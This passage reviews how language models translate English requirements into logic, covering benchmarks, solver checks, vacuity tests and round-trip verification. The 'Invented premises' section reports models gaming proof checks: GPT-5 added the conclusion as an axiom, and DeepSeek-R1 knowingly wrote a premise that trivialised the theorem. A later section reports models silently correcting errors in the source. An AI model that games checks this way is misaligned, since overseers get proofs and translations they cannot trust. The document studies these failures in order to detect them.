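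Models sometimes make atoms too coarse, combining claims that should be separate. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify the atoms in 144 sentences of propositional logic. "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute" should yield two atoms, each negated, but several models turned the whole sentence into one. With a brief prompt, the models' F1 scores, which penalize missing and extra atoms, ranged from 25% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 79% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With a detailed prompt, every model scored above 77%. These are old models, but the experiment is one of the few that used propositional logic, and it suggests that detailed instructions prevent many of these errors.

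### Separating errors from ambiguity

A formula that differs from a reference formula is wrong only if no admissible reading of the text supports it. Reading "shut down or sound an alarm" as "one but not both" is admissible, and the formula for that reading permits 14 cases. The invented rule in the table permits only 11, because it forbids shutting down and sounding the alarm together even when the plant is cool, which no reading of the sentence supports.

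*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the temporal logic example "every request is followed by a grant." The grant could come in the same step, in the next step, or at any later time. A benchmark that stores only one of these readings will mark the other two as errors.

The reference formula may also be wrong. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026) examined MALLS, a set of 28,000 English sentences with first-order translations, all generated by GPT-4. Human annotators verified 1,000 of these pairs for use as a test set. Their guidelines let them accept either "all" or "some" when the sentence had no explicit word for it, and treated "if … then", "and" and "exactly when" as sometimes interchangeable. For "A turtle has a shell and can swim", the guidelines accept a formula stating only that some swimming turtle with a shell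 exists, and also one that is true when there are no turtles. A faithful translation can be marked wrong when compared with references like these. Confusing the connectives would cause the same problem in propositional logic, where T∧C and T→C agree in only two of four cases.

Expert-written data has faults as well. FOLIO is a set of 487 short stories with premises, conclusions and expert translations into first-order logic. Kim and colleagues found seven problems with contradictory premises and one with a wrong answer among 203 of its problems. In another dataset, Multi-LogiEval, they found questions with two readings. One, whose ambiguity is entirely propositional, asks, "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" The answer is yes if the question is read as a conditional, but no if it is read as a claim that both things happened, because the premises imply that Alex did not get sunburnt.

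### What SATBench measures

The accuracy figures for VeriTrans come from 2,100 logic puzzles that Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) built in *SATBench* to test how well models reason. A program first samples a formula made of clauses. GPT-4o then invents a story and gives each atom a meaning in it. In one story, three musicians each decide whether to perform in jazz and in rock. Finally, GPT-4o writes one English condition for each clause, such as "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz." An average puzzle has about 21 clauses and 555 words.

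Text produced this way differs from real requirements. Each condition has exactly one intended formula, a simple "or" of atoms and negated atoms. The atoms are defined, and the story is designed so that each can be true or false independently of the others. Wei and colleagues also removed puzzles that proved hard to translate, namely those whose conditions GPT-4o judged not to match the formula and those where a model's translation back into logic changed the solver's answer. A high score on the remaining puzzles is therefore a best case for translation accuracy.

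Liu and colleagues report that VeriTrans's formulas give the expected label, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", on 94.46% of the puzzles, including 99.81% of the satisfiable ones and 89.13% of the unsatisfiable ones. They do not state the size of each group, but an even split would give almost exactly the overall figure. With 1,050 puzzles in each group, VeriTrans would make about 2 errors on satisfiable puzzles and 114 on unsatisfiable ones, so about 98% of its label errors would turn "unsatisfiable" into "satisfiable".

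A small puzzle adapted from Wei and colleagues shows what such an error means:

- Carol performs in rock.
- If Carol performs in rock, Bob performs in jazz.
- If Bob performs in jazz, so does Alice.
- Alice does not perform in jazz.

These four conditions contradict each other, but any three of them can hold together. Adding conditions can't remove the contradiction, so if the label changes to "satisfiable", the formula must permit at least one case that the text forbids. The model has lost, weakened or altered a constraint, but the label alone isn't enough to determine which.

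Losing a constraint does not change the label of a satisfiable puzzle, because weakening a satisfiable formula leaves it satisfiable. An invented constraint changes the label only if it rules out every solution. A translator that answered "Alice performs in jazz" to every puzzle would get all the satisfiable ones right and all the unsatisfiable ones wrong. VeriTrans's 99.81% is therefore weak evidence of faithful translation. If its model loses constraints equally often in both groups, about a tenth of the satisfiable puzzles also have defective formulas that count as correct. The true share could be higher, since a lost constraint changes the label of an unsatisfiable puzzle only if the contradiction depends on it.

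For the same reason, the asymmetry doesn't prove that VeriTrans drops constraints more often than it adds spurious ones. The test would miss most of the spurious ones.

Other figures in the paper support the suspicion that the label test misses errors. Liu and colleagues report "CNF equivalence" rates for four groups of puzzles, which average about 84% over all 2,100 puzzles. They do not explain how they measured equivalence. If the name is accurate, about 330 formulas were not equivalent to the reference, but only about 116 gave the wrong label. The label test would then have missed roughly two-thirds of the wrong formulas.

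### Invented premises

A wrong formula can help a model complete its task. Kim and colleagues use the term formalization gaming for errors that allow a proof to succeed when a faithful translation would not. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 first-order problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. The model had to write each problem's premises as axioms in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker, and then prove the conclusion, prove its negation, or report that neither was provable. Lean checks the proof but accepts any axioms, much as a SAT solver accepts any formula.

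In the first set of experiments, each model wrote the axioms and the proof together. Some prompts specified which answer to prove, and some added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. When the requested answer was wrong, the models mostly reported failure.

The models proved 124 answers that disagreed with the datasets. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, rated the axioms faithful in 95 of these cases. A faithful translation with a valid proof should give the right answer, so many of these disagreements probably come from faulty labels, ambiguous wording or mistakes by the judge. But the hint seemed to have an effect, since the judge found unfaithful axioms in 17 of the 49 disagreements that arose with the hint and 12 of the 75 that arose without it.

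The results changed when Kim and colleagues split the task in two. One call wrote the axioms and the statement to prove, and a second call had to supply the proof without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, or about 12%. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these:

| What GPT-5 added | Runs |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
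| A fact with no basis in the premises or common knowledge | 13 |
| An axiom that created a contradiction | 12 |
| Other errors | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

The additions tended to follow failed proof attempts. They were easy to find because a program could compare the axioms before and after the second call.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second call. It made its errors earlier, in the translation, where there was nothing to compare against. In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a further fact connecting Tokyo to those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion, even though it had written in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem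 trivial." The judge did not detect the error. Kim and colleagues do not count such cases, so it is hard to know how common they are.

GPT-5's kind of fabrication is less of a concern in a pipeline like VeriTrans, because a solver does the reasoning and no model can add formulas after the translation. DeepSeek-R1's kind can still occur. Suppose the translating model is told that an engineer hopes to prove that an alarm always sounds when the plant is hot and its cooling is offline. The original requirement doesn't entail this claim, since a shutdown would also satisfy the requirement. But if the model translates the requirement as (T∧C)→A, the solver will confirm the claim. It seems safer to withhold such claims from the translating model.

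Adding common knowledge is less clearly an error. A solver may need the fact that a temperature above 90 degrees is also above 80, even if the document never mentions it. Keeping such facts in a separate list, marked as background, lets a reviewer see that they did not come from the text.

### Silent correction

Some translations are wrong because they correct mistakes in the source text. Suppose a manual requires an alarm when the plant is hot and cooling is "online", a misprint for "offline". If a model writes "offline" in its translation, it hides the mistake from the people who could fix the manual.

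In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured this behaviour in mathematics. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as error-free, and had a language model alter each one slightly to make it invalid. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automated prover tried to prove or refute each translation. The translator had silently corrected an invalid step if its translation was provable, and had introduced an error if the translation of a valid step was refutable.

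The method depends on the altered steps being invalid. A panel of three models judged 97.8% of them invalid, and human annotators who checked 219 items agreed with one of those models, GPT-5.2, 95.9% of the time. The method can miss errors if the prover fails or if a mistranslation happens to be true when the original is true, so the measured rates of unfaithful translation are lower bounds.

All four of the small models trained specifically for this kind of translation silently corrected many invalid steps. Goedel was the best of the four at translating valid steps, but it silently corrected invalid ones most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training models to produce correct, provable statements also teaches them to repair errors. The four general-purpose models (GPT 5.2, Qwen Plus, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) had lower rates of silent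 correction throughout. Claude and Gemini also made fewer detectable errors overall than any of the specialized models.

A small change to a problem can introduce a translation error. A specialized model called Kimina treated x as a real number in one problem, but declared it a natural number after a number in the problem was changed. The problem assumed that 3ˣ = 5, which no natural number satisfies, so the translated claim was vacuously true. The propositional equivalent is an implication whose "if" part can never be true.

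Silent correction matters for requirements because people often formalize them to find contradictions, which a correction would hide. VeriTrans's label errors have the same effect, turning contradictory text into a satisfiable formula. Its model may have repaired some puzzles or just dropped clauses, and the published figures don't show which.

### Valid syntax and wrong meaning

Across several logics, models write well-formed formulas more reliably than correct ones. In tests by Andresel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, translated 70 requirements into temporal logic. Without extra tools, 95.7% of its formulas were well formed, but only 68.5% had the right meaning. The requirements included several paraphrases of the same rule, so these scores reflect some variation in wording.

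Danso and colleagues found lower scores on 447 temporal requirements from textbooks and a benchmark of tricky cases. Averaged over seven models and all the prompts, about 49% of the formulas were well formed and 24% were equivalent to the reference. Scores varied widely, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 72% when it wrote formulas as Python code, which prevents many syntax errors.

Danso and colleagues tested entailment in each direction, so their results also show whether a formula was too weak or too strong. On average, 10.1% of formulas were strictly too weak and 7.1% strictly too strong. In a later test, Claude 4.5 translated a sample of 56 requirements, with the atoms supplied and no examples in the prompt. The percentages correspond to 54 scored formulas, of which 25 were equivalent, 14 too weak, 4 too strong and 11 neither. These labels follow the definitions given with the results, but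 elsewhere the researchers describe the overall pattern as a tendency towards "over-specification", which would mean the reverse, so it is uncertain whether weak or strong errors were more common.

Most of the errors involved the scope of temporal operators, such as confusing "always" with "eventually". Propositional logic has no such operators, so the error rates don't apply to it. A propositional formula can still be well formed and have the wrong meaning, though, since a parser would accept every formula in the table at the start of this section.

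*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) appears to show an even larger gap. It tested 30 models on turning English comments into complete specifications in TLA+, a language that engineers use to describe distributed systems. GPT-5's specifications passed the parser on all 26 test items, but only 7 passed the model checker, a program that explores a system's possible states. Among 25 open models, the best pass rates under any prompting method were 26.6% for the parser and 8.6% for the checker.

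The checker's results are a poor measure of whether a specification describes the right system. When the open models were prompted with the same method as GPT-5, about 97% of their checker failures came from faults in the test set-up, such as missing files. A specification can also satisfy every property that the checker tests and still describe the wrong system.

### Whether benchmarks understate the models

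Brunello and colleagues argue, partly because of how benchmarks assign scores, that models translate into first-order logic better than published scores suggest. In FOLIO's test, a model translates a whole story and is scored on whether the conclusion then gets the right label, so one bad sentence can lower the score as much as ten. A model that translated 90% of sentences correctly, with independent errors, would get every sentence right in only 53% of six-sentence stories. GPT-4's score of about 52% on FOLIO, without examples in the prompt, is therefore compatible with fairly good translation of individual sentences. Wrong labels can also go unnoticed in FOLIO, as they do in SATBench, so the test can either understate or overstate translation quality.

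MALLS uses a different score, the share of truth assignments on which two formulas agree. Brunello and colleagues show that it can penalize a good translation for its choice of predicates. For the sentence "Every country located in EU is an EU country", one formula might use separate predicates for being a country and being in the EU, while another uses a single predicate for both. Both formulas are reasonable, but they score only 7/8.

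Brunello and colleagues instead give the model the vocabulary and its definitions, then use a solver to test whether the model's formula is equivalent to the reference. To rule out memorized answers, they added tasks where the model must pick the right formula from a set of near-copies or rank them by how close they are to the sentence. The near-copies differ by a single connective, quantifier or negation. GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and two Qwen3 models did well, which Brunello and colleagues take as evidence that these models understand the logic of single sentences. Models designed to represent texts as lists of numbers did much worse.

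Their argument fits Vossel and colleagues' earlier finding that supplying the predicate names raised accuracy from 39% to 70%. It casts less doubt on the results of Danso and colleagues, who supplied the atoms in their main tests and still found many errors, though mostly in older models and in the use of temporal operators. For propositional requirements, a competent model with a fixed list of atoms will probably translate a clear, self-contained sentence correctly most of the time. The error rates measured on 2023–2025 models likely overstate those of late-2026 models. Better models still have to deal with unclear sentences, missing context and mistakes in the source document, which a benchmark of clean single sentences doesn't test.

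## Checks with a parser, a solver and test cases

Programs can reject some bad translations before anyone reads them. A parser checks only a formula's form. A solver needs more computation, and it finds rules that contradict or duplicate one another, or that can never apply. A person has to judge concrete cases to find out whether the rules match what their author meant.

### Form and vocabulary

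A parser confirms that a formula is well formed, and a lookup confirms that it uses only declared atoms. The lookup stops a model from adding a second alarm atom. Neither check can detect declared atoms that are arranged incorrectly, as in the reversed implication (S∨A)→(T∧C).

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested a purely structural gate for first-order logic, which accepts any well-formed formula. Clark and Katz made a single change to each correct formula, such as reversing an implication or removing a negation. The gate rejected none of the 49,839 altered formulas across three datasets.

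The gate did better on formulas that three small language models had written themselves. Of 3,000 translations of long, deliberately difficult sentences, 1,288 were malformed, and the gate rejected them all. It accepted all 692 correct formulas and rejected 56% of the wrong ones, for an average of 77.9%, compared with 63.9% for the best validator built on a language model. But it also accepted 1,020 wrong formulas, so about 60% of the formulas it accepted were wrong. It would catch fewer errors from stronger models, which rarely write malformed formulas, as Newcomb and Ochoa found.

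Returning error messages to the model has a similar limit. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on translating a logic textbook into Lean. In one mode, the model could compile its code, read the errors and try again. On whole subsections, this raised the share of outputs that compiled but not the share that matched the reference, which stayed below 10% for every model. On single definitions and theorems, this mode helped modestly, and the best score was 20.3%. Most outputs that compiled without matching the reference had the expected structure but the wrong meaning. The scores are somewhat too low because the scoring program can fail to recognize equivalent statements. Lean is much richer than propositional logic, but the same limit applies to both because a compiler's error messages contain no information about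 what the English means.

In the same project, an agent building the reference version left two side conditions out of a rule for proving "for all" statements. Lean accepted the rule, and earlier checks missed the omission. It was discovered only because agents kept failing to prove a later theorem and a human expert traced the failure to the definition.

A coverage check tests whether the formulas represent every concept in the source. If the running example becomes (T∧C)→S, the alarm is missing. The check is only partly mechanical, since someone or something has to decide which concepts a sentence mentions. Amazon's policy checker produces a "fidelity report" with coverage and accuracy scores, and links each rule and variable to statements in the source document, according to *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The page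 also gives an example in which a student's claim to be allowed to submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note" may pass the checker if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

### Questions for a solver

A solver can test a set of n rules for internal faults by asking whether certain combinations are satisfiable:

| Check | What the solver tries to satisfy | Solver calls | What "unsatisfiable" means |
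|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | All the rules | 1 | The rules contradict one another |
| Always true | The negation of one rule, alone | n | The rule forbids nothing |
| Redundancy | The negation of one rule, plus all the other rules | n | The other rules already imply it |
| Dead condition | All the rules, plus one rule's condition | n | The rule can never apply |
| Clash | All the rules, plus the conditions of two rules | n(n−1)/2 | The two rules can never apply together |

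A consistency check is a weak test of "if … then" rules. The rules are all true when none of their conditions holds, so even badly translated rules usually pass.

A formula that is always true often comes from a mistaken atom. If a model writes T in place of S in the running example, it gets (T∧C)→(T∨A), which is always true because the condition includes T, and T is enough to make the conclusion true.

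Redundant rules are harder to interpret, since many documents state the same rule more than once, but they can also result from translation errors. Suppose a manual requires an alarm at every shutdown, S→A, and adds that the alarm need not sound for a shutdown during repairs. A model that drops "need not" will translate the exception as (R∧S)→A, which S→A already implies. A reviewer who asks why the manual would include a redundant rule may find the mistake.

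### Locating a contradiction

Suppose a model translates the instructions for an overheating drill into five formulas:

- T∧C: the plant is hot and its cooling is offline.
- (T∧C)→(S∨A): if so, the plant shuts down or sounds an alarm.
- S→A: a shutdown always comes with an alarm.
- R→C: cooling is offline during repairs.
- ¬A: no alarm sounds.

The instructions contain everything except ¬A, which the model added. The plant's two rules together require an alarm whenever the plant is hot and its cooling is offline, so the formulas contradict one another.

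A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a group of formulas that cannot all be true together, but removing any one of them ends the contradiction. A program can find such a group by leaving out each formula in turn. If the rest still contradict one another, it discards that formula. Otherwise it puts the formula back. In the drill, the program discards only R→C, but the same procedure can reduce hundreds of rules to a handful. A reviewer who compares the four remaining formulas with the instructions will find no source for ¬A.

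The subset doesn't show which of its members is wrong. Deleting S→A would resolve the contradiction just as deleting ¬A would, so a program that repairs specifications by deleting rules could remove a real safety requirement. The document itself may also be contradictory, in which case a faithful translation should be unsatisfiable. Since a specification can contain several contradictions, the search has to start again after each repair.

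### Rules that never apply

The drill's contradiction depends on T∧C, the formula for a hot plant with its cooling offline. The other four formulas are satisfiable together, but only if that emergency never happens, because the invented ¬A rules it out. A consistency check on those four misses the error. A dead-condition check finds it by adding T∧C, which makes the rules unsatisfiable.

A formula that is true only because its condition never arises is vacuously true. Engineers first studied vacuity when using model checkers to test designs against temporal logic properties. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the standard example, a property requiring the system to eventually acknowledge every request. Any system that never produces a request satisfies this property, so a successful check may hide a fault that blocks requests. *LASA* (2025) applies the same idea to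 hardware security properties generated with the help of language models.

A newly translated specification may have no design to test it against. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, therefore defines vacuity for a specification on its own. A formula is inherently vacuous if some part of it could be replaced by anything without changing the cases the formula permits. A propositional version of one of the paper's examples is (B→G)∧(¬B→G), which requires granting access if the system is busy and also if it is not. The formula is equivalent to G, so B has no effect, although whoever wrote the rule presumably thought it did.

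To test whether part of a formula φ is irrelevant, a program replaces that part with a new atom x to get φ′, then checks whether φ can be true while φ′ is false. If it cannot, the part is irrelevant. For temporal logic, Fisman and colleagues proved that detecting inherent vacuity is no harder, in the worst case, than testing satisfiability. In propositional logic, the test takes one solver call for each part.

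Some vacuity warnings are false alarms. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes that in studies of real projects, engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem. In the running example, S→A means that every shutdown comes with an alarm, so the words "shut down or" make no difference. A stricter version of the test, which examines each occurrence of an atom separately, would flag the S in (T∧C)→(S∨A) even though both translations are correct.

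The clash check finds a fault with the denied-boarding exception in An and colleagues' airline refund policy that the consistency and dead-condition checks miss. Let O mean that the flight operated, V that the passenger travelled, D that the airline denied boarding, and E that the passenger is eligible for a refund. The program wrote (O∧¬V)→¬E for the general rule and D→E for the exception. Each rule's condition can hold separately, but together the rules exclude O∧¬V∧D, the case of a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated. Building the exception into the general rule, as (O∧¬V∧¬D)→¬E, fixes the fault.

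Testing every pair of rules in a long policy takes a lot of computation. The 1,467 rules from An and colleagues' 274-page document form more than a million pairs. A program could start with rules whose conclusions directly oppose each other. It would still report some harmless pairs, because the conditions of many rules rightly exclude each other.

Repairing a clash can introduce a new error. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of one rule that makes full-time employees eligible for leave and another that makes anyone with six months' service or less ineligible. It recommends merging them into a single rule that makes full-time employees with more than six months' service eligible. This ends the clash, but the merged rule doesn't make anyone ineligible, so if it replaces both originals, the policy no longer rules out leave for a full-time employee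 in their third month. Narrowing the first rule and keeping the second would be safer.

### An invented rule that passes every check

In the next example, the model again invents the last formula:

- (T∧C)→(S∨A): if the plant is hot and its cooling is offline, it shuts down or sounds an alarm.
- R→C: cooling is offline during repairs.
- R→A: an alarm sounds during repairs.

All three formulas are well formed and use declared atoms, and every concept in the source appears in them. Making all five atoms true satisfies the formulas and all their conditions at once, so there is no contradiction, dead condition or clash. No formula is always true or follows from the other two, and every part of each formula affects which cases the set permits.

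The manual permits 22 of the 32 possible cases, but these formulas permit only 19. The three missing cases involve repairs with cooling offline and no alarm. No test of the formulas alone can reveal the error, because another plant could have exactly these rules. Requiring a source sentence for each formula might help, but a model that invents R→A could cite the sentence about repairs that it translated as R→C.

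### Scenarios for a person to judge

A solver can turn formulas into concrete cases that a person can judge without reading logic. To show what R→A forbids, it looks for a case that breaks this rule and obeys the other two. It might return a plant under repair, with its cooling offline, a normal temperature, no shutdown and no alarm. If an engineer says this is allowed, R→A is wrong. Finding the case takes no extra computation, because the redundancy check already runs the same search and marks the rule as redundant if no such case exists.

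Permitted scenarios expose rules that are too weak. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes a policy under which full-time employees with at least 12 months' service are eligible for parental leave. The solver may produce a scenario in which an employee who has worked for 3 months is eligible. A reviewer who rejects this scenario learns that the rule makes some people eligible but excludes no one. The formula may well be a literal translation of a sentence whose author meant that only these employees are eligible. The gap is then in the text, and comparing the formula with the text would probably miss it.

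Amazon's generator produces scenarios that the rules permit and shows the most suspicious ones first. The reviewer marks each as realistic or not and explains any rejection. Invented restrictions are hard to find this way because they remove scenarios from the permitted set. A reviewer could approve every scenario for the plant under repair without learning that R→A had ruled out three legitimate cases. A generator should therefore show forbidden scenarios too.

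Scenarios are most efficient when there are two candidate formulas. Suppose a rule has ten conditions and one conclusion, and a rival version omits one of the conditions. The two differ in only 1 of 2,048 cases, where the omitted condition is false, the other nine are true and the conclusion is false. A tester would need about 1,400 random cases for an even chance of hitting that case. An equivalence check finds it directly, and a single answer from the reviewer then eliminates at least one candidate.

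This method works only for alternative specifications that someone has thought of. With five atoms, there are 2³² different specifications, about four billion, and each scenario settles one of 32 cases. A few well-chosen scenarios can rule out the likely mistakes, but a complete guarantee would require answers for all 32 cases, and each additional atom doubles that number. Reviewers can also misjudge a scenario, especially one that lists dozens of variables.

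### Vetting a policy at Amazon

Amazon's checker combines many of these methods. An and colleagues describe a linter that reports unused variables, contradictory rules, and groups of rules that share no variables with the rest. Such a group may cover a separate topic or result from giving one concept two names. The linter would miss the plant's second alarm atom, because the rule S→B still shares S with the other rule.

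For manual review, the checker displays each rule in formal notation and in structured English. Fixed templates produce the English, so no language model can introduce errors at this step. Reading every rule carefully gives strong assurance, but becomes difficult when many rules interact.

The checker also runs two kinds of test. Solver-generated scenarios involve no translation, so an unexpected result must come from the rules. People write the question-and-answer tests, which also check the step that translates a chatbot's answer into logic. These tests can show that the checker reads "2 years" as 2 months because a variable's description doesn't mention the conversion. AWS recommends starting with scenarios and fixing the rules before writing question-and-answer tests.

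An and colleagues tried this process on Ryanair's refund policy. They compared the automatically generated rules with a version that people had revised, using 62 test items drawn from the policy itself, a language model and three people. Recall here means the share of correct answers that the checker approved:

| | Before vetting | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 11 of 44 (25%) | 20 of 44 (45.5%) |
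| Wrong answers approved | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The paper gives the false positive rate before vetting as 8.7%, but 2 of 18 wrong answers is 11.1%. With so few wrong answers, the fall from two false positives to none could easily be chance. The gain in recall is more substantial, but only about a third of the tests were held out, so the reviewers may have fitted some changes to tests they had already run. Even after several person-hours of work, the checker approved fewer than half of the correct answers.

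The type of failure helped the reviewers find the cause. When the checker could not translate an answer, or translated it inconsistently, the policy usually needed new or clearer variables. A verdict of "impossible" consistently indicated conflicting rules. For the passenger denied boarding, the checker returned that verdict with the general rule and the exception, a pair similar to a minimal unsatisfiable subset.

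Other problems were in the policy's wording. Under the policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes people who travelled anyway. The policy also doesn't specify what happens when a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. A solver cannot settle these questions, and a reviewer without authority over the policy can only guess the answers.

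In June 2026, Amazon added two automated ways to refine a policy, one of which uses tests that customers have written (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). Automation could save reviewers much of their time, but rules adjusted until they pass a set of tests may still be wrong in cases the tests don't cover. Customers would be wise to keep some tests out of the refinement and use them only to judge the result.

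## Translating the formula back, or asking another model to judge it

The invented rule R→A, "an alarm sounds during repairs", passes every solver check because those checks never use the manual's text. Developers use language models to compare a formula with its source text in two ways. In a round-trip check, a model translates the formula back into English, and a program or another model compares the result with the original. In direct judging, a model reads the requirement and the formula together and decides whether they match. Either method could expose R→A, since nothing in the manual corresponds to it. But both rely on a model's reading of English, which also produced the error.

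Round-trip translation was used to filter formalized mathematics before anyone applied it to requirements. Amster and colleagues recount that the builders of Lean Workbook, a large set of problems in Lean, translated each formal statement back into English and asked a model whether the result posed the same problem as the original. Later systems differ mainly in how they make the comparison.

### Counting shared words

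VeriTrans compares the texts by their words. GPT-4o-mini receives the formula and the meanings of its atoms, but not the original text, and writes an English description. A program then scores the description's similarity to the original with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard way of weighting words. In its textbook form, the weight of word w in text d is

weight(w, d) = tf(w, d) × ln(N / n(w)),

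where tf(w, d) is the number of times w occurs in d, N is the number of texts in some collection, and n(w) is the number of those texts that contain w. Words that occur in almost every text, such as "the", get little weight. Each text becomes a list of weights, and the similarity of texts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

cos(a, b) = Σ a(w)b(w) / (√Σ a(w)² × √Σ b(w)²).

The cosine is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when the texts share no words. VeriTrans multiplies it by 100 and accepts formulas that score at least 75. On SATBench, 1,422 of the 2,100 formulas met this threshold.

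Word order has no effect on this score. Suppose the requirement is "if the valve is open then the pump is off" and the model reverses the implication, so the back-translation reads "if the pump is off then the valve is open". Both sentences contain the same words the same number of times, so the cosine is 1 and the score is 100, however the words are weighted. But the reversed formula allows the pump to run while the valve is open, which the requirement forbids.

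Adding "not" barely lowers the score either. If every word has equal weight, "if the valve is open then the pump is not off" scores 14/√(14×15), or 97, against the same sentence without "not". *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example for BLEU, another measure of word overlap. Inserting "not" into a sentence about the weather reversed part of its meaning, but the BLEU score was still 0.74 out of 1.

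Missing conditions can also be harder to detect in long texts. An average SATBench puzzle has about 21 conditions. If they shared no words and their weight vectors had equal magnitude, a back-translation that kept k of them would score 100×√(k/21). The score would be 98 with one condition missing and 76 with nine missing. Real conditions share names and verbs, which would raise these scores. This is a serious weakness for VeriTrans, because nearly all of its label errors involve constraints that its model lost, weakened or altered.

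A correct formula can also score badly. One SATBench condition reads "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz." A model might describe its formula as "If Carol performs in rock, then Bob performs in jazz", which is logically equivalent. With equal weights, this scores 71 and fails.

Liu and Srivastva acknowledge both problems, stating that their procedure "does not test semantic equivalence between N and F", where N is the text and F the formula, and that a low score does not mean the formula is wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, they take high average scores to confirm that hallucination is rare, which doesn't follow if the score can't detect a reversed implication.

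The score gives some information about the errors VeriTrans's own model makes. Of the formulas scoring at least 90, 98.3% matched the reference, compared with 54.1% of those scoring below 70, though the paper doesn't explain how it measured equivalence. A likely reason is that a garbled or badly incomplete formula produces a description with noticeably different words.

### Comparing what the two texts mean

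An entailment model estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Running it in both directions is a stricter test than counting words. The formula has added nothing if the original entails the back-translation, and has lost nothing if the back-translation entails the original. With a perfect entailment model, this test would reject the converse of the valve requirement, because neither sentence entails the other.

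Real entailment models are less dependable. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied one to rules from Texas law. The model often classed a back-translation as stricter than the original only because the back-translation was wordier. They also note that overlapping words bias such models, so the models are likely to fail on cases like a reversed implication.

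*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* describes Monty, a tool that translates English comments into Java assertions. Entailment proved too sensitive to phrasing in early attempts, so Monty uses clausal coverage instead. A model describes the assertion in English, lists the substantive clauses in both the description and the original comment, and checks that each list covers the other. It then gives a score from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for a perfect match. Monty averages eight such scores and rejects the assertion if the average is below 0.6.

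In one example, a comment specifies that inserting an element at a valid index puts it at that index. One candidate assertion required the index to be less than the size of the list, which wrongly excluded insertion at the end. The model flagged the missing case, and the candidate's average score was 0.525.

Clausal coverage improved modestly on other methods. The developers measured how often a randomly chosen correct assertion scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% for an uninformative score. With the model GPT-oss, clausal coverage reached 65.9%, direct judging 62.2%, a simple round trip 61.0% and two-way entailment 60.8%. Without the surrounding code as context, clausal coverage fell to 61.8%. Propositional requirements usually have no accompanying code, but definitions of the atoms might provide similar context.

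The filter probably added little with GPT-oss on the main dataset, although the precision figures look better than these results. Precision is the share of accepted formulas that are correct. It was 88.1%, but GPT-oss's first attempt was already correct 85.3% of the time.

### Returning to logic

Differences in wording don't matter if the comparison is between two formulas. In *Can LLMs Converse Formally?*, Karia, Dobhal and colleagues (2024) built such a test. A program generates a random formula, one copy of a model describes it in English, and a second copy turns the description back into a formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. Later that year, Karia and colleagues developed the test into a benchmark called ∀uto∃val ("AutoEval"), which also covers first-order logic and regular expressions. The benchmark needs no human-written answers because the starting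 formula serves as the reference.

Models from 2024 often failed to recover the original formula. GPT-4 succeeded on more than 95% of propositional formulas written as lists of clauses, but its accuracy on formulas with arbitrary structure fell as they grew. It made errors with parentheses in its descriptions and sometimes swapped one atom for another when translating back. In ∀uto∃val, none of 17 models succeeded on more than half of the logic formulas that had over 20 operators and were not in clause form. Today's models would do better, but it still seems sensible to check each requirement separately instead of translating a whole specification there and back at once.

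A model could also pass by making two errors that cancel out. Let p be the chance that the model describes a formula correctly, q the chance that it translates a description correctly, and h the chance that a second error happens to restore the original meaning. Karia and colleagues estimate the chance of a false pass as

(1−p) × (1−q) × h.

With p = q = 0.9 and h = 0.1, this is one in a thousand. Multiplying the error rates assumes the two errors are independent.

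This figure does not apply to requirements, because a requirement starts as English. The model first translates the text into a formula φ. It then describes φ in English and translates that description into a second formula, φ′. The solver compares φ only with φ′, not with the original text, so a single error in the first translation goes undetected if the model describes and retranslates φ correctly.

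Suppose each of the three steps is correct 90% of the time, independently, and errors never cancel out. A correct φ passes 0.9×0.9 = 81% of the time, and so does a wrong one. The check therefore rejects 19% of the formulas, but the share that are correct stays at 90%. It helps only if the model also tends to have trouble describing or retranslating the formulas it gets wrong. That may well be true of long or convoluted requirements, but the connection is indirect.

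### Misreadings that cancel out

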